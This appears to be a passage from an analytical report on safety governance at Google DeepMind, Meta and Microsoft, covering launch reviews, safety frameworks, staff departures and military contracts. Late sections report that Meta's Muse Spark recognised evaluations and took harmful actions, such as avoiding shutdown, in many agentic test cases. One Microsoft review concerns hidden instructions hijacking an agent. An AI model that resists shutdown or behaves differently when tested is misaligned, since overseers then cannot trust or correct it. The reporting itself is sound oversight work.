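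Two of these bodies belong to DeepMind. The Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired in 2024 by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and head of responsibility Helen King, reviews projects and launches. The AGI Safety Council, which Legg leads, focuses on extreme risks from very powerful systems. The framework also allows for review by a compliance council in Google's trust and safety organisation.

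The councils are in effect a release gate, but they are run by insiders and lack the outside chair and legally backed powers of OpenAI's safety committee. Neither council is publicly known to have refused a release, though they could have stopped launches privately or persuaded developers to fix problems first. Their judgement also depends on evidence from testers, so taking experts on biological and chemical risks out of DeepMind affects the councils too.

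### Slow before ChatGPT, hasty after it

Google had a chatbot it could have released well before ChatGPT. In 2020 its researchers Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer built Meena, which developed into the model LaMDA. They wanted the public to try it, but executives refused because they thought it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 to start their own chatbot company. DeepMind was also cautious. It described a chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022 but kept it as a research project, and Hassabis told *Time* that he would "advocate not moving fast and breaking things".

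Google's caution was defensible given what it knew. These models invented facts and could be offensive, and billions of people relied on Google for accurate information. But the company also earned most of its money from adverts beside search results, and a good chatbot might replace those results, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the caution came from concern for users.

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google declared a "code red". In February 2023 it announced its own chatbot, Bard, with an advert in which Bard made a mistake about a space telescope. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In April, Bloomberg reported that employees who tested Bard before launch had called it "a pathological liar" and asked the company not to release it. It also reported that Gennai had overruled members of her Responsible Innovation team who had concluded that Bard was not ready.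 Gennai disputed this. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who had decided on a limited experimental launch.

The launch was the worse of the two decisions. Google had learned that people would put up with a chatbot that made mistakes, and it labelled Bard an experiment, but nothing suggests that Bard had become much more reliable in those few months. A competitor's success had made the executives willing to accept more risk. Being separate from the developers didn't help the reviewers, because they could only advise. The episode also suggests that a parent's profits don't necessarily make an AI unit patient. Google could easily afford to wait, but its executives thought that the business supplying those profits was in danger.

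### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late model card

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, Google's term for a system card. Within days anyone could use the model for free. Google published the card on 16 April. It was only six pages long, and critics found too little in it to judge whether the company had followed its own framework. In a later version of the card, Google reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but not the critical level.

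Google explained that the first release was "experimental" and that it would publish full documentation when the model became generally available. It said it had tested the model for safety before the release. In August 2025, sixty British politicians signed a letter from the campaign group PauseAI accusing Google of breaking a promise about openness it had made at an AI summit in Seoul the year before. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

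The failure was probably more in disclosure than in testing, and it caused no known harm, but it was still a poor decision. A system card is most useful while people are deciding whether and how to use a model, and an experiment open to anyone online exposes the public to the same risks as a normal launch. The experimental label also mattered for the safety framework, which ties some of its strictest requirements to general availability. If a product team can postpone those requirements by calling a launch experimental, the people under the most pressure to release can decide when the requirements apply.

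### Coding and the missed dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google recovered well at first. In November 2025 Gemini 3 briefly overtook its competitors' models, and OpenAI declared a code red of its own. But OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead in coding, which soon became one of the most profitable uses of AI.

An engineer at DeepMind told Nolan that the trouble had started in the summer of 2025, when the company gave coding too little priority because it was preoccupied with protecting search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. In May 2026 Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro at its annual conference and promised it for the following month. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and still had not released the model in August. Cai's sources said Google had held it back after internal tests showed it lagged behind rivals in areas including coding. Some people at the company also blamed low morale, according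 to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Google's spokesperson acknowledged to Nolan that the company needed to improve in coding and said its teams were working on it.

People inside and around Google give opposite explanations for the neglect. According to the engineer, DeepMind paid too much attention to Google's existing business. The executives who complained about Hassabis thought he paid too little attention to business of any kind, and Cai reports that DeepMind pursued a wider range of research than its rivals. Both explanations could be true, because Gemini's developers could have been busy defending search while much of the rest of the lab worked on science. Under either explanation, DeepMind had more to do than a company like Anthropic, which could put most of its effort into a few products.

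It is fairly clear that Google should have known better in 2025, since Anthropic had released its coding tool Claude Code that February and programmers were already paying for such products. Gemini 3's good results that autumn then made the weakness look less urgent. Holding back a disappointing model in 2026 was a better decision than announcing a date for it. However, the delay is not evidence that Google's safety reviews can stop a launch, because the model was reportedly held back for being uncompetitive.

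The consequences were less severe than they would have been for an AI-first lab. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing firm Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do well without it because it also has chips, a cloud business and popular products. Google had started training Gemini 4 before it released 3.5 Pro. By late October, a version of Gemini 4 open only to selected users had reached first place on Artificial Analysis's index.

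Google lost a lot of researchers. Shazeer, brought back in 2024 to co-lead Gemini, left for OpenAI in June, and Jumper left for Anthropic the same week. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with Jumper on AlphaFold, also joined Anthropic. David Silver, one of DeepMind's best-known researchers, had left earlier in the year to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion. After Dean and Vinyals left in August, Kavukcuoglu was the only Gemini leader still at Google.

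Employees told Nolan that people left for several reasons, including frustration at being behind and generous offers from rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic could also offer shares before their stock market listings, which Google could not match because it has been public since 2004. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said that people burn out. Google said that talent moves regularly between technology companies, and it has paid some staff large retention bonuses. Losing experienced people affects safety because they know how earlier models went wrong. Overwork affects it too, because a tired team in a hurry is more likely to skip a test.

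### The Pentagon contract

In 2018 around 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that broke international norms. Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind signed a public pledge that year not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

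Google dropped the two exclusions from its principles in February 2025. Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, defended the new version, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. In April 2026 Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others accepted similar terms, while Anthropic had refused them.

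More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter urging Pichai not to go ahead. Nolan places the letter after the deal, but IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that Google signed the deal hours after the letter became public, by which time it had more than 600 names. If so, Pichai knew of the objections and had very little time to consider them, though he may have heard the same arguments for months.

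The fullest inside account comes from Alex Turner, who resigned in June over the contract after more than two years on DeepMind's safety team. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) argues that the contract's restrictions were even weaker than those in OpenAI's agreement. He also said that Google "affirms it can't veto usage" and agreed to modify its safety filters for the government (Fortune, 2026). Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, called the restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

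Turner had tried to prevent the deal by appealing to the people with the most influence. He persuaded Dean to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, which Turner acknowledges broke with the company's position, but Dean did not threaten to leave. Turner then wrote to Hassabis proposing a set of limits and checks for government contracts. According to Turner, Hassabis told him to send the proposal to two senior policy staff, who did nothing with it before Google signed. Turner wrote in Transformer that he learned of the signing late at night from a group chat and that Google never announced it internally.

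This is one man's account of a campaign he lost, and a busy chief executive might reasonably send a proposal about contracts to the people who handle policy. Google also had to consider that the government had just punished Anthropic for refusing. Still, the company handled the decision badly. It had recruited people with promises about weapons, then abandoned those promises without giving staff a way to get a reasoned answer. Hassabis maintains that "nothing's changed about our principles", which is hard to reconcile with the published text.

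*Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, an online commentary, objects to the claim that nothing had happened. It would have accepted that Pichai overruled Hassabis, but notes that this would mean Hassabis's strategy of steering Google from within was failing. It is not publicly known whether Hassabis opposed the contract, though he might have had grounds to object under the terms of the 2014 sale. By 2026 DeepMind's models were Google's models, and Google decided who could buy them.

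Staff have also had less room to protest. In April 2024, Google dismissed 28 employees over protests against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. The next day, Pichai told staff that the company was "a business" and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". He said in the same message that he wanted to preserve open discussion, so an employee worried about a military contract might not know whether they could raise it.

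In May 2026 a group of DeepMind staff in London launched a bid for union recognition. Nolan describes it as the first at a frontier AI lab and traces it to the removal of the weapons pledge the year before. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. In those talks, the two sides have disagreed over which employees the union would represent. Google says it will negotiate in good faith. A recognised union could bargain over pay and working conditions and might win some protection for people who object to a project, but it would not automatically get a say in which customers Google serves.

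## Meta: from an open research lab to a superintelligence group under the chief executive

Unlike Google, which bought its best-known AI lab, Facebook built its own. In December 2013 Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder and chief executive, hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to start Facebook AI Research, known as FAIR. LeCun has said his conditions were that he would stay in New York, keep his professorship at New York University, and publish the lab's research.

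FAIR worked much like a university department. Researchers chose their own problems, published most of what they found and gave away their code, including PyTorch, which became the standard software for building neural networks. A separate applied group put useful ideas into Facebook's products. This arrangement attracted scientists who would not otherwise have worked for a social media company, but it left FAIR with little experience of releasing products to the public. In November 2022 the lab released a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for scientists, and withdrew it three days later after users showed that it wrote convincing nonsense.

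In February 2023 FAIR, the research lab at Meta (formerly Facebook), released a language model called LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody leaked the weights. Also in February, Zuckerberg announced a new product group for generative AI, which Ahmad Al-Dahle ran under the chief product officer. That group built the later Llama models, and Meta let almost anyone download them. Meta could not recall a model once people had downloaded it, so it had more reason to be careful before a release than OpenAI, which could restore an older version of GPT-4o when a new one caused problems.

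FAIR kept its freedom but lost much of its importance. It had to compete with the product group for computing power, and many of LLaMA's creators left, two of them to found the French company Mistral. Joelle Pineau had directed the lab since 2023, and Fortune (2025) describes her as the face of Meta's open approach. She announced her departure in April 2025, a few days before Meta released Llama 4.

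### Llama 4 and the version nobody could download

Meta released two Llama 4 models on Saturday 5 April 2025. It advertised that one of them, Maverick, had come second on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. But the version on LMArena differed from the one Meta was giving away. Meta called it an "experimental chat version" in the announcement, and said in a note to a chart that it had been optimised for conversation. It wrote long, cheerful answers full of emojis, which voters liked. The public version came 32nd when LMArena tested it a few days later.

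LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and LMArena changed its own rules. Some people also accused Meta of training the models on benchmark questions. Al-Dahle said this was "simply not true" and attributed the uneven quality users reported to software that still needed adjusting.

LeCun told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He added that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun had just left the company on poor terms with its new AI leadership, and he had not run the Llama project. His account is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, since a team can avoid training on test questions and still choose the highest-scoring version of a model for each test.

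Meta disclosed the special version, so this was not a simple deception. But it was a poor decision, because developers use such rankings to choose a model and Meta had every reason to expect them to compare the two versions. It is not publicly known who approved the claim. Nobody came to harm, but the episode should worry anyone who relies on Meta's safety tests, because a company can also choose which version of a model to test for dangers. Llama 4's model card, which ConductAtlas quotes, described extra attention to weapons, child safety and cyberattacks but contained almost no test results in those areas, so readers had little to check.

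### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Zuckerberg started asking outsiders for advice that April, including Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old head of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that the two men spoke for about 44 minutes, and that two days later Wang sent a long memo recommending a small team of exceptional people and a willingness to start from scratch.

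In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI and made Wang its first chief AI officer. It put all its AI work into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in almost everything. In *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, Goldman (2025) pointed out that Wang was not a computer scientist and that Meta's researchers might not accept him.

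In August Wang divided the organisation into four groups, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*, which summarises a Bloomberg report:

- TBD Lab, under Wang himself, develops the large language models.
- FAIR, under Robert Fergus, continues long-term research.
- Products and applied research, under Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, puts models into Meta's apps.
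- MSL Infra, under Aparna Ramani, looks after the data centres and other infrastructure.

Shengjia Zhao, a former OpenAI researcher, became chief scientist. All the leaders reported to Wang, who reported to Zuckerberg. By January 2026, The Information listed nearly 30 people who reported directly to Wang. This puts many specialists only two levels below Zuckerberg, but a manager with that many direct reports can't spend long with any of them, including anyone worried about a test result.

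FAIR suffered most from the new arrangement. The Information reported in October 2025 that FAIR researchers now needed extra approval to publish, and that LeCun had considered resigning over it. Later that month Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR, the product teams and the infrastructure group, but none from TBD Lab. Wang told staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". He was probably right, but some of those conversations help a company discover that a decision is wrong.

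LeCun announced his departure in November to found a company working on AI that learns how the physical world behaves. He had long argued that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, so he disagreed with Meta's main research direction as well as its management. He later called Wang young and inexperienced in research. He also said that nobody tells a researcher like him what to do, and FAIR had largely operated that way for most of its history.

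### Pay, departures and constant reorganisation

Meta's August 2025 AI reorganisation was its fourth in six months, according to The Information, as cited by Capital Brief. It dissolved AGI Foundations, a group that had existed for only a few months.

In March 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta was creating an applied AI engineering organisation under its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg 'Sidelining' Meta's Highest-Paid Executive* interpreted this as a loss of influence for Wang. That seems doubtful, because a month later Wang's group launched its first model and a new company policy gave him power over releases. In June, an executive responsible for part of a restructuring around AI agents left months after her appointment, according to The News International's *Meta's top AI product executive is leaving the company* (2026).

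*Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Meta also offered some researchers pay packages of more than $100 million, usually spread over several years. Such offers could easily divide an organisation, since the newcomers earned far more than colleagues who had been there for a decade, some of whom then lost their jobs.

Some of the recruits did not stay. *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*, a press report from August 2025, says that within days of arriving, Zhao threatened to return to OpenAI, and received the title of chief scientist shortly afterwards. Meta replied that Zhao had been the scientific lead from the start, that it had waited for the team to be in place before formalising the title, and that some departures were normal in an organisation of that size.

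Reporters sometimes exaggerated the departures. The Decoder (2025), citing *Wired*, reported that Avi Verma and Ethan Knight had each spent less than a month at Meta before returning to OpenAI. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge (*What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*) that Knight was the only active member of TBD Lab to have left, and that Verma had never started there. Other departing staff had worked elsewhere in the organisation.

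*The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch a package that could be worth $1.5 billion over six years, a claim Meta called inaccurate and ridiculous. He joined that October. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he left eleven months later, having delayed his departure until Meta had launched its new models and assistant. Meta also kept hiring. Luke Metz joined from OpenAI, where he had returned from a startup earlier the same year (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

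The group still produced good models despite the upheaval. It released its first, Muse Spark, after a nine-month rebuild, and followed it in October 2026 with Muse Wonder, which Meta considers a frontier model. Mike Proulx of the research firm Forrester told Goldman in 2025 that frequent changes of direction come "with the territory" in such a fast race.

But a group can be good at building models and still be bad at hearing about their faults. Employees need some trust to tell a powerful colleague that a launch should wait, and people who have known each other for six months under three different managers have had little time to develop it. High pay makes this harder if most of it arrives in later years, because an employee who falls out with management may lose a lot of money. Anthropic's staff have a similar financial reason to stay silent, but many also joined for the company's safety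 mission, which may make them more willing to complain.

### Scattered safety staff and automated reviews

Meta once had two central teams that studied the harm its technology might do. It disbanded the smaller one, Responsible Innovation, in 2022. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who later led OpenAI's Preparedness team, had built the other, Responsible AI, which worked on problems such as bias. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had broken up Responsible AI, sending most of its members to the generative AI product group and the rest to infrastructure. Meta said the members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

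The move brought safety staff closer to the models but left them somewhat less independent, as happened at Google the following year. They also lost a leader whose main job was safety.

Most products at Meta also go through a company-wide risk review. The review grew after a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, which fined the company $5 billion over privacy and required it to review new products for privacy risks. For years, human reviewers examined planned changes and could delay a launch until the product team had dealt with their objections.

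In May 2025 NPR reported on internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90 percent of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Former employees feared that engineers would in effect be judging their own products. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complicated problems. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive subjects, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and said automation had made some of the work unnecessary.

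There is a good case for automating routine reviews, because a reviewer who sees hundreds of trivial changes will get bored and miss the important one. The weak point is the questionnaire, because the product team's own answers help decide whether a change counts as low-risk. A team may not know that it has built something dangerous, and a team in a hurry has reason not to check carefully.

### The chatbot rules that several departments approved

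Human reviewers at Meta had meanwhile failed badly. On 14 August 2025 Reuters published parts of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out for staff and contractors what Meta's chatbots could say. It allowed the chatbots "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", and gave an example of a bot praising an eight-year-old's body. It prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. It also let the bots write false stories about public figures if the stories carried a disclaimer, and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

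According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, and removed the examples involving children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesperson, Andy Stone, said those examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and admitted that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

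Meta's explanation is hard to reconcile with the list of approvals. If the passages were mistakes, several departments that read them, or should have, let them through. Otherwise, those departments agreed that the behaviour was acceptable. Meta has not publicly explained how the approval worked, so outsiders can only guess which happened.

According to the document, the standards did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable answers, only what the company would tolerate. That makes it easy for each reviewer to approve something they dislike. A lawyer checks whether an answer is legal, a policy specialist asks whether Meta can defend it, and an engineer wants a rule precise enough to apply. None of them necessarily has the job of asking whether a chatbot should flirt with a child. The chief ethicist might have been expected to ask, but adding the last of several signatures to a 200-page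 document is very different from having the power and time to rewrite it.

As critics of the three lines of defence would have predicted, having many reviewers did not improve the review. With Bard, Google's reviewers reportedly objected and a manager overruled them, but at Meta, as far as the public record shows, the people who were supposed to object signed off. Adding more departments would probably not have helped, but one person with a duty to protect children and the right to refuse approval might have.

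The disclosure led a US senator to open an investigation and 44 attorneys general to write to AI companies about children's safety. It also led Meta to make changes that it could have made before launch. The company retrained its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and discussions of self-harm, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters.

### One executive who builds the models and approves them

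Meta has since moved towards putting a single person in charge of frontier models. Its first safety framework, published in February 2025, left the final decision on a release to an unnamed "leadership team" (Meta, 2025). The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, accompanied Muse Spark in April 2026 and names the posts of chief AI officer and director of alignment and risk.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
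|---|---|---|
| Who approves a model | A leadership team | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, and loss of human control |
| "Critical" risk | Stop development until safeguards are adequate | Continue only if safeguards bring risk down to an acceptable level |
| "High" risk | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Release only with proven safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
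| Public reports | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report with each frontier release |

Removing the words "stop development" makes less practical difference than it suggests, because Meta's old policy also let work resume once the company had found adequate safeguards. The clearer loss is that staff can now continue if they judge the risk acceptable, whereas the old policy told them to pause first and investigate afterwards. The new policy is stricter in one important respect, because a model can now reach the critical level during development if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. Previously, it counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" one.

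Who makes that judgement matters more than the wording. The director of alignment and risk works for the chief AI officer, Wang, who also runs TBD Lab, where Meta develops its language models. One passage of the framework lets either of them approve a release, while another requires Wang's approval. Either way, Wang is responsible for having a model ready and also decides, directly or through a subordinate, whether it is safe. Jared Kaplan's double role at Anthropic creates a similar weakness, but under Anthropic's policy the chief executive is also involved and a separate trust is informed.

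The framework describes three other checks at Meta: a mandatory company-wide risk review before launches, an internal governance function that periodically examines how the company manages risk, and board oversight. It doesn't say that any of them can overrule Wang on a catastrophic risk. Meta is also developing a procedure for staff to report breaches, anonymously if they wish, with protection from retaliation. The reports will all go to the governance function, Wang and the director, so an employee worried about Wang or the director would have reason to hesitate before reporting.

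Meta has also had trouble staffing its safety work. In June 2026 it hired the founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a startup that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026) lists Bo Li, Sanmi Koyejo and the Berkeley professor Dawn Song among the hires. By early October Meta was letting them go. According to *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026), Stone blamed clashing work styles and said that the labs remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk. This may have been an ordinary failed acquisition, but Meta lost a group of experienced outsiders who might have been more willing than Wang's own recruits to question a launch.

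### What Meta published with the Muse models

Meta's safety documents improved greatly in 2026. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is more than 150 pages long and includes many unflattering results. Meta rated the model's chemical and biological weapons risk as high before safeguards, and as moderate or lower after it added filters, refusals and monitoring. Meta also did not release the model's weights, so users could not simply remove these protections as they could with Llama.

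According to the report, Wang and the director of alignment and risk set the risk ratings in consultation with the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams, which signed off on them. Before the full launch, Meta gave early versions to a small percentage of users, but only after a preliminary assessment and with the biological and chemical safeguards switched on. This was better than Google's practice with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where some of the requirements were postponed because the model was labelled "experimental".

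Meta's timing in publishing its full report was no better than Google's. Muse Spark launched on 8 April. That day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) promoted the new reports and promised to explain "where our evaluations fell short". The full report is dated 28 April, when people had already been using the model for almost three weeks.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. A model that notices a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Meta found an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities, and decided that this was no reason to hold back the launch. The decision was defensible, but it depended on Meta's own analysis, which is less reliable when a model can recognise tests.

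Muse Spark also did badly on Agentic Misalignment, a test of whether a model working independently takes harmful actions, for instance to avoid being shut down. It took such actions in 47.7 percent of cases, against none for the OpenAI and Anthropic models that Meta tested. Meta argued that this was not yet relevant because its assistant couldn't act through other companies' tools. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, records a fall to 1.1 percent. Meta then launched its Muse agent, which carries out tasks for users, in September. However, Muse Spark 1.1 scored nearly twice as high on a test of how well it understands its own situation, so some of the improvement could come from recognising that it was being tested.

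The July model was also much better at hacking, and Meta could no longer rule out high risk in cybersecurity before safeguards were applied. Yet the report has only a short paragraph on how Meta approved the release, and it names no decision-makers. Meta had promised in its framework that these reports would describe the internal process behind each release. Leaving it out made the report less useful just as the model became more dangerous and outside developers gained access to it.

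Meta also published separate safety documents for other versions. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version that uses several agents to think for longer, and the model card for *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a smaller model, rates its biological and chemical risk. When Meta introduced its agent in September, it also published *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), a long explanation of the security design. Meta's October announcement, *Muse Wonder* (2026), linked to that model's card on the day of launch.

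### The case for a founder in control

Zuckerberg controls roughly 60 percent of Meta's shareholder votes, so the board cannot remove him the way OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in 2023. Outside shareholders could not remove him even if they all agreed.

This has advantages. When Llama 4 disappointed, Zuckerberg could replace its leadership and pay for a new start without first persuading investors. Meta expects to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on data centres and other long-term investments in 2026, nearly twice as much as in 2025. On the podcast that Witman describes, Wang said that the finance chief, Susan Li, repeatedly took him aside to warn that a bad model would be "very, very bad in financial terms". An ordinary chief executive might have lost the job before the results were known. The rebuild worked, at least technically, and the Muse app quickly became the most popular free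 app in Apple's American store.

The same power could serve safety, because a founder whom nobody can dismiss can delay a model for six months and accept a fall in the share price. Responsibility is also clear, which it was not when several departments approved the chatbot rules. Wang takes the dangers seriously, at least in public. *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Wang's warning in November that humanity may lose control of AI.

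Meta's AI work then depends on what Zuckerberg wants. According to 전, he thinks that developers rather than regulators should set the pace of AI. He has been wrong before, when he spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual worlds that few people visited, and nobody at Meta could stop him.

Two Reuters reports provide some evidence of how Zuckerberg used his influence over safety rules. In August 2025, Reuters reported that he had scolded product managers for being too cautious with chatbots, because the restrictions made the chatbots boring. In January 2026, it described internal messages from New Mexico's child safety lawsuit against Meta. In one, staff recorded that he wanted the rules on romantic and sexual chatbot conversations to be less restrictive than they had proposed. Meta said that the state had chosen documents selectively, and that the messages showed Zuckerberg wanted to keep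 explicit chatbots away from younger users. Both accounts may be accurate, since he could have opposed explicit conversations with children and still pushed for looser rules elsewhere. But even if he never overrules reviewers, they will probably propose fewer restrictions if they know he thinks restrictions make chatbots boring.

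## Microsoft: central review, a partner's models and a lab of its own

At Microsoft, a central office and hundreds of employees in the product groups use a written standard to decide whether models are safe, whereas at Meta the executive who builds the frontier models also makes that decision. For years, however, Microsoft's most capable models came from OpenAI, and Microsoft could not use its own rules to control how OpenAI trained them. The two companies therefore set up a joint safety board, but Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on the public without waiting for the board's approval.

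### The Office of Responsible AI

The Office of Responsible AI, set up in 2019, writes Microsoft's rules for AI and examines the riskiest projects. Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, runs it from the legal and policy division under Brad Smith, the company's president. This separates the office from executives who have launch dates to meet. It also puts reviewers in the division that deals with governments, as Google did with its responsibility staff in 2026.

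The main rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, sets out how product teams should identify, measure and reduce a system's risks before release. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a new version of the standard with separate requirements for models, developer platforms and finished applications. Frontier models, agents and chatbots that hold emotionally sensitive conversations must meet extra requirements.

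An employee planning a release answers a few factual questions, and software then selects the requirements that match the release's level of risk. In the year to June 2026, nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through review. The process depends heavily on the product team's answers, as Meta's automated reviews do, although Microsoft has added quality checks.

A project needs a closer examination, called a Sensitive Uses review, if people could foreseeably use or misuse it in one of these ways:

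- It could affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, for instance by deciding who gets health care first.
- It could cause serious physical or psychological injury.
- It could restrict human rights, as cameras that recognise people in public places might.

The office has handled more than 1,900 such cases since 2019, over 450 of them in the latest year. One was Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings. The reviewers worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. They worried that instructions hidden in a document or web page could take control of the agent. The developers made Cowork ask before sending or changing anything, unless the user had already given permission. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and to all customers in June.

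Employees called responsible AI champions help teams inside the product groups apply the standard. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* for 2023, the wider responsible AI community grew from 350 people to more than 400 in the second half of that year. Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, lead a council of senior executives that meets quarterly to oversee the work, and a committee of the board of directors follows progress. In the three lines of defence model, the product teams would be the first line and Crampton's office the second.

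The office can restrict or forbid some uses of AI. In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a severe risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that the company says it has declined to build some applications. In 2022 Microsoft withdrew tools that claimed to read people's emotions from their faces, and began requiring customers to apply for access to facial recognition.

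The central rules have stopped some products. The clearest examples involve harm to an identifiable person, which is what the Sensitive Uses criteria describe best. Microsoft added a separate framework for dangers such as biological weapons only in February 2025. The number of reviews is also a poor measure of how strict they are. Figures on how many launches the reviewers refused or delayed, and for how long, would be more useful.

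### What the ethics and society team did

Until March 2023, Microsoft also had an ethics and society team of engineers, designers and philosophers, who helped product teams turn the company's principles into design decisions. A former member told Platformer (*Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*) that colleagues would read the principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team showed them how the principles applied and wrote rules where none existed. It also invented a role-playing game in which designers imagined the harm a product might do.

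The team had about 30 members in 2020. In October 2022 Microsoft cut it to about seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting at which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the decision. He said that Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused but said the team was evolving and would not disappear. Five months later Microsoft laid off the remaining members as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company.

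Microsoft responded that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over the previous six years, both in product teams and in Crampton's office. Montgomery had argued that the work belonged with the teams building the products. He was partly right, since the move gave specialists better access to those teams, but they also lost some independence because they now worked for managers who wanted to launch.

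The team never had the power to stop a launch. In 2022 its members warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's image model, could imitate living artists so well that people could hardly tell the copies from the originals. They suggested blocking artists' names in prompts. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking them. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

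When Microsoft closed the team, it lost people whose job was to look for problems that no rule yet covered. The formal reviews continued, but Scott, who had reportedly pressed for speed, helps lead the council that oversees them.

### A safety board shared with OpenAI

Microsoft had early access to OpenAI's new models and could put them into its own products, so either company could release one to the public. The Deployment Safety Board was meant to stop them from doing so too soon. In its submission to the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft said that the companies had established the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model above a threshold needed a review before its first release or its use in another product, including a search for abilities that the developers had not known about. Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models reviewed.

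Little is publicly known about who sat on the board or how it settled disagreements between the companies. According to accounts of its work, its approval was compulsory. But the board was outside both companies' chains of command, so it could stop a product team only if that team's managers enforced the decision.

### GPT-4 in India

In late 2022, months before OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft tested an early version of the model on some Bing users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had not obtained the joint board's approval. He had heard that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing's strange behaviour and then did nothing to prevent a wider launch.

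Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, initially denied this, saying the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He also said a predecessor of the safety board had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 product in early 2023. This is hard to reconcile with the submission, which dates the board's processes to 2021, unless the board had existed in some earlier form.

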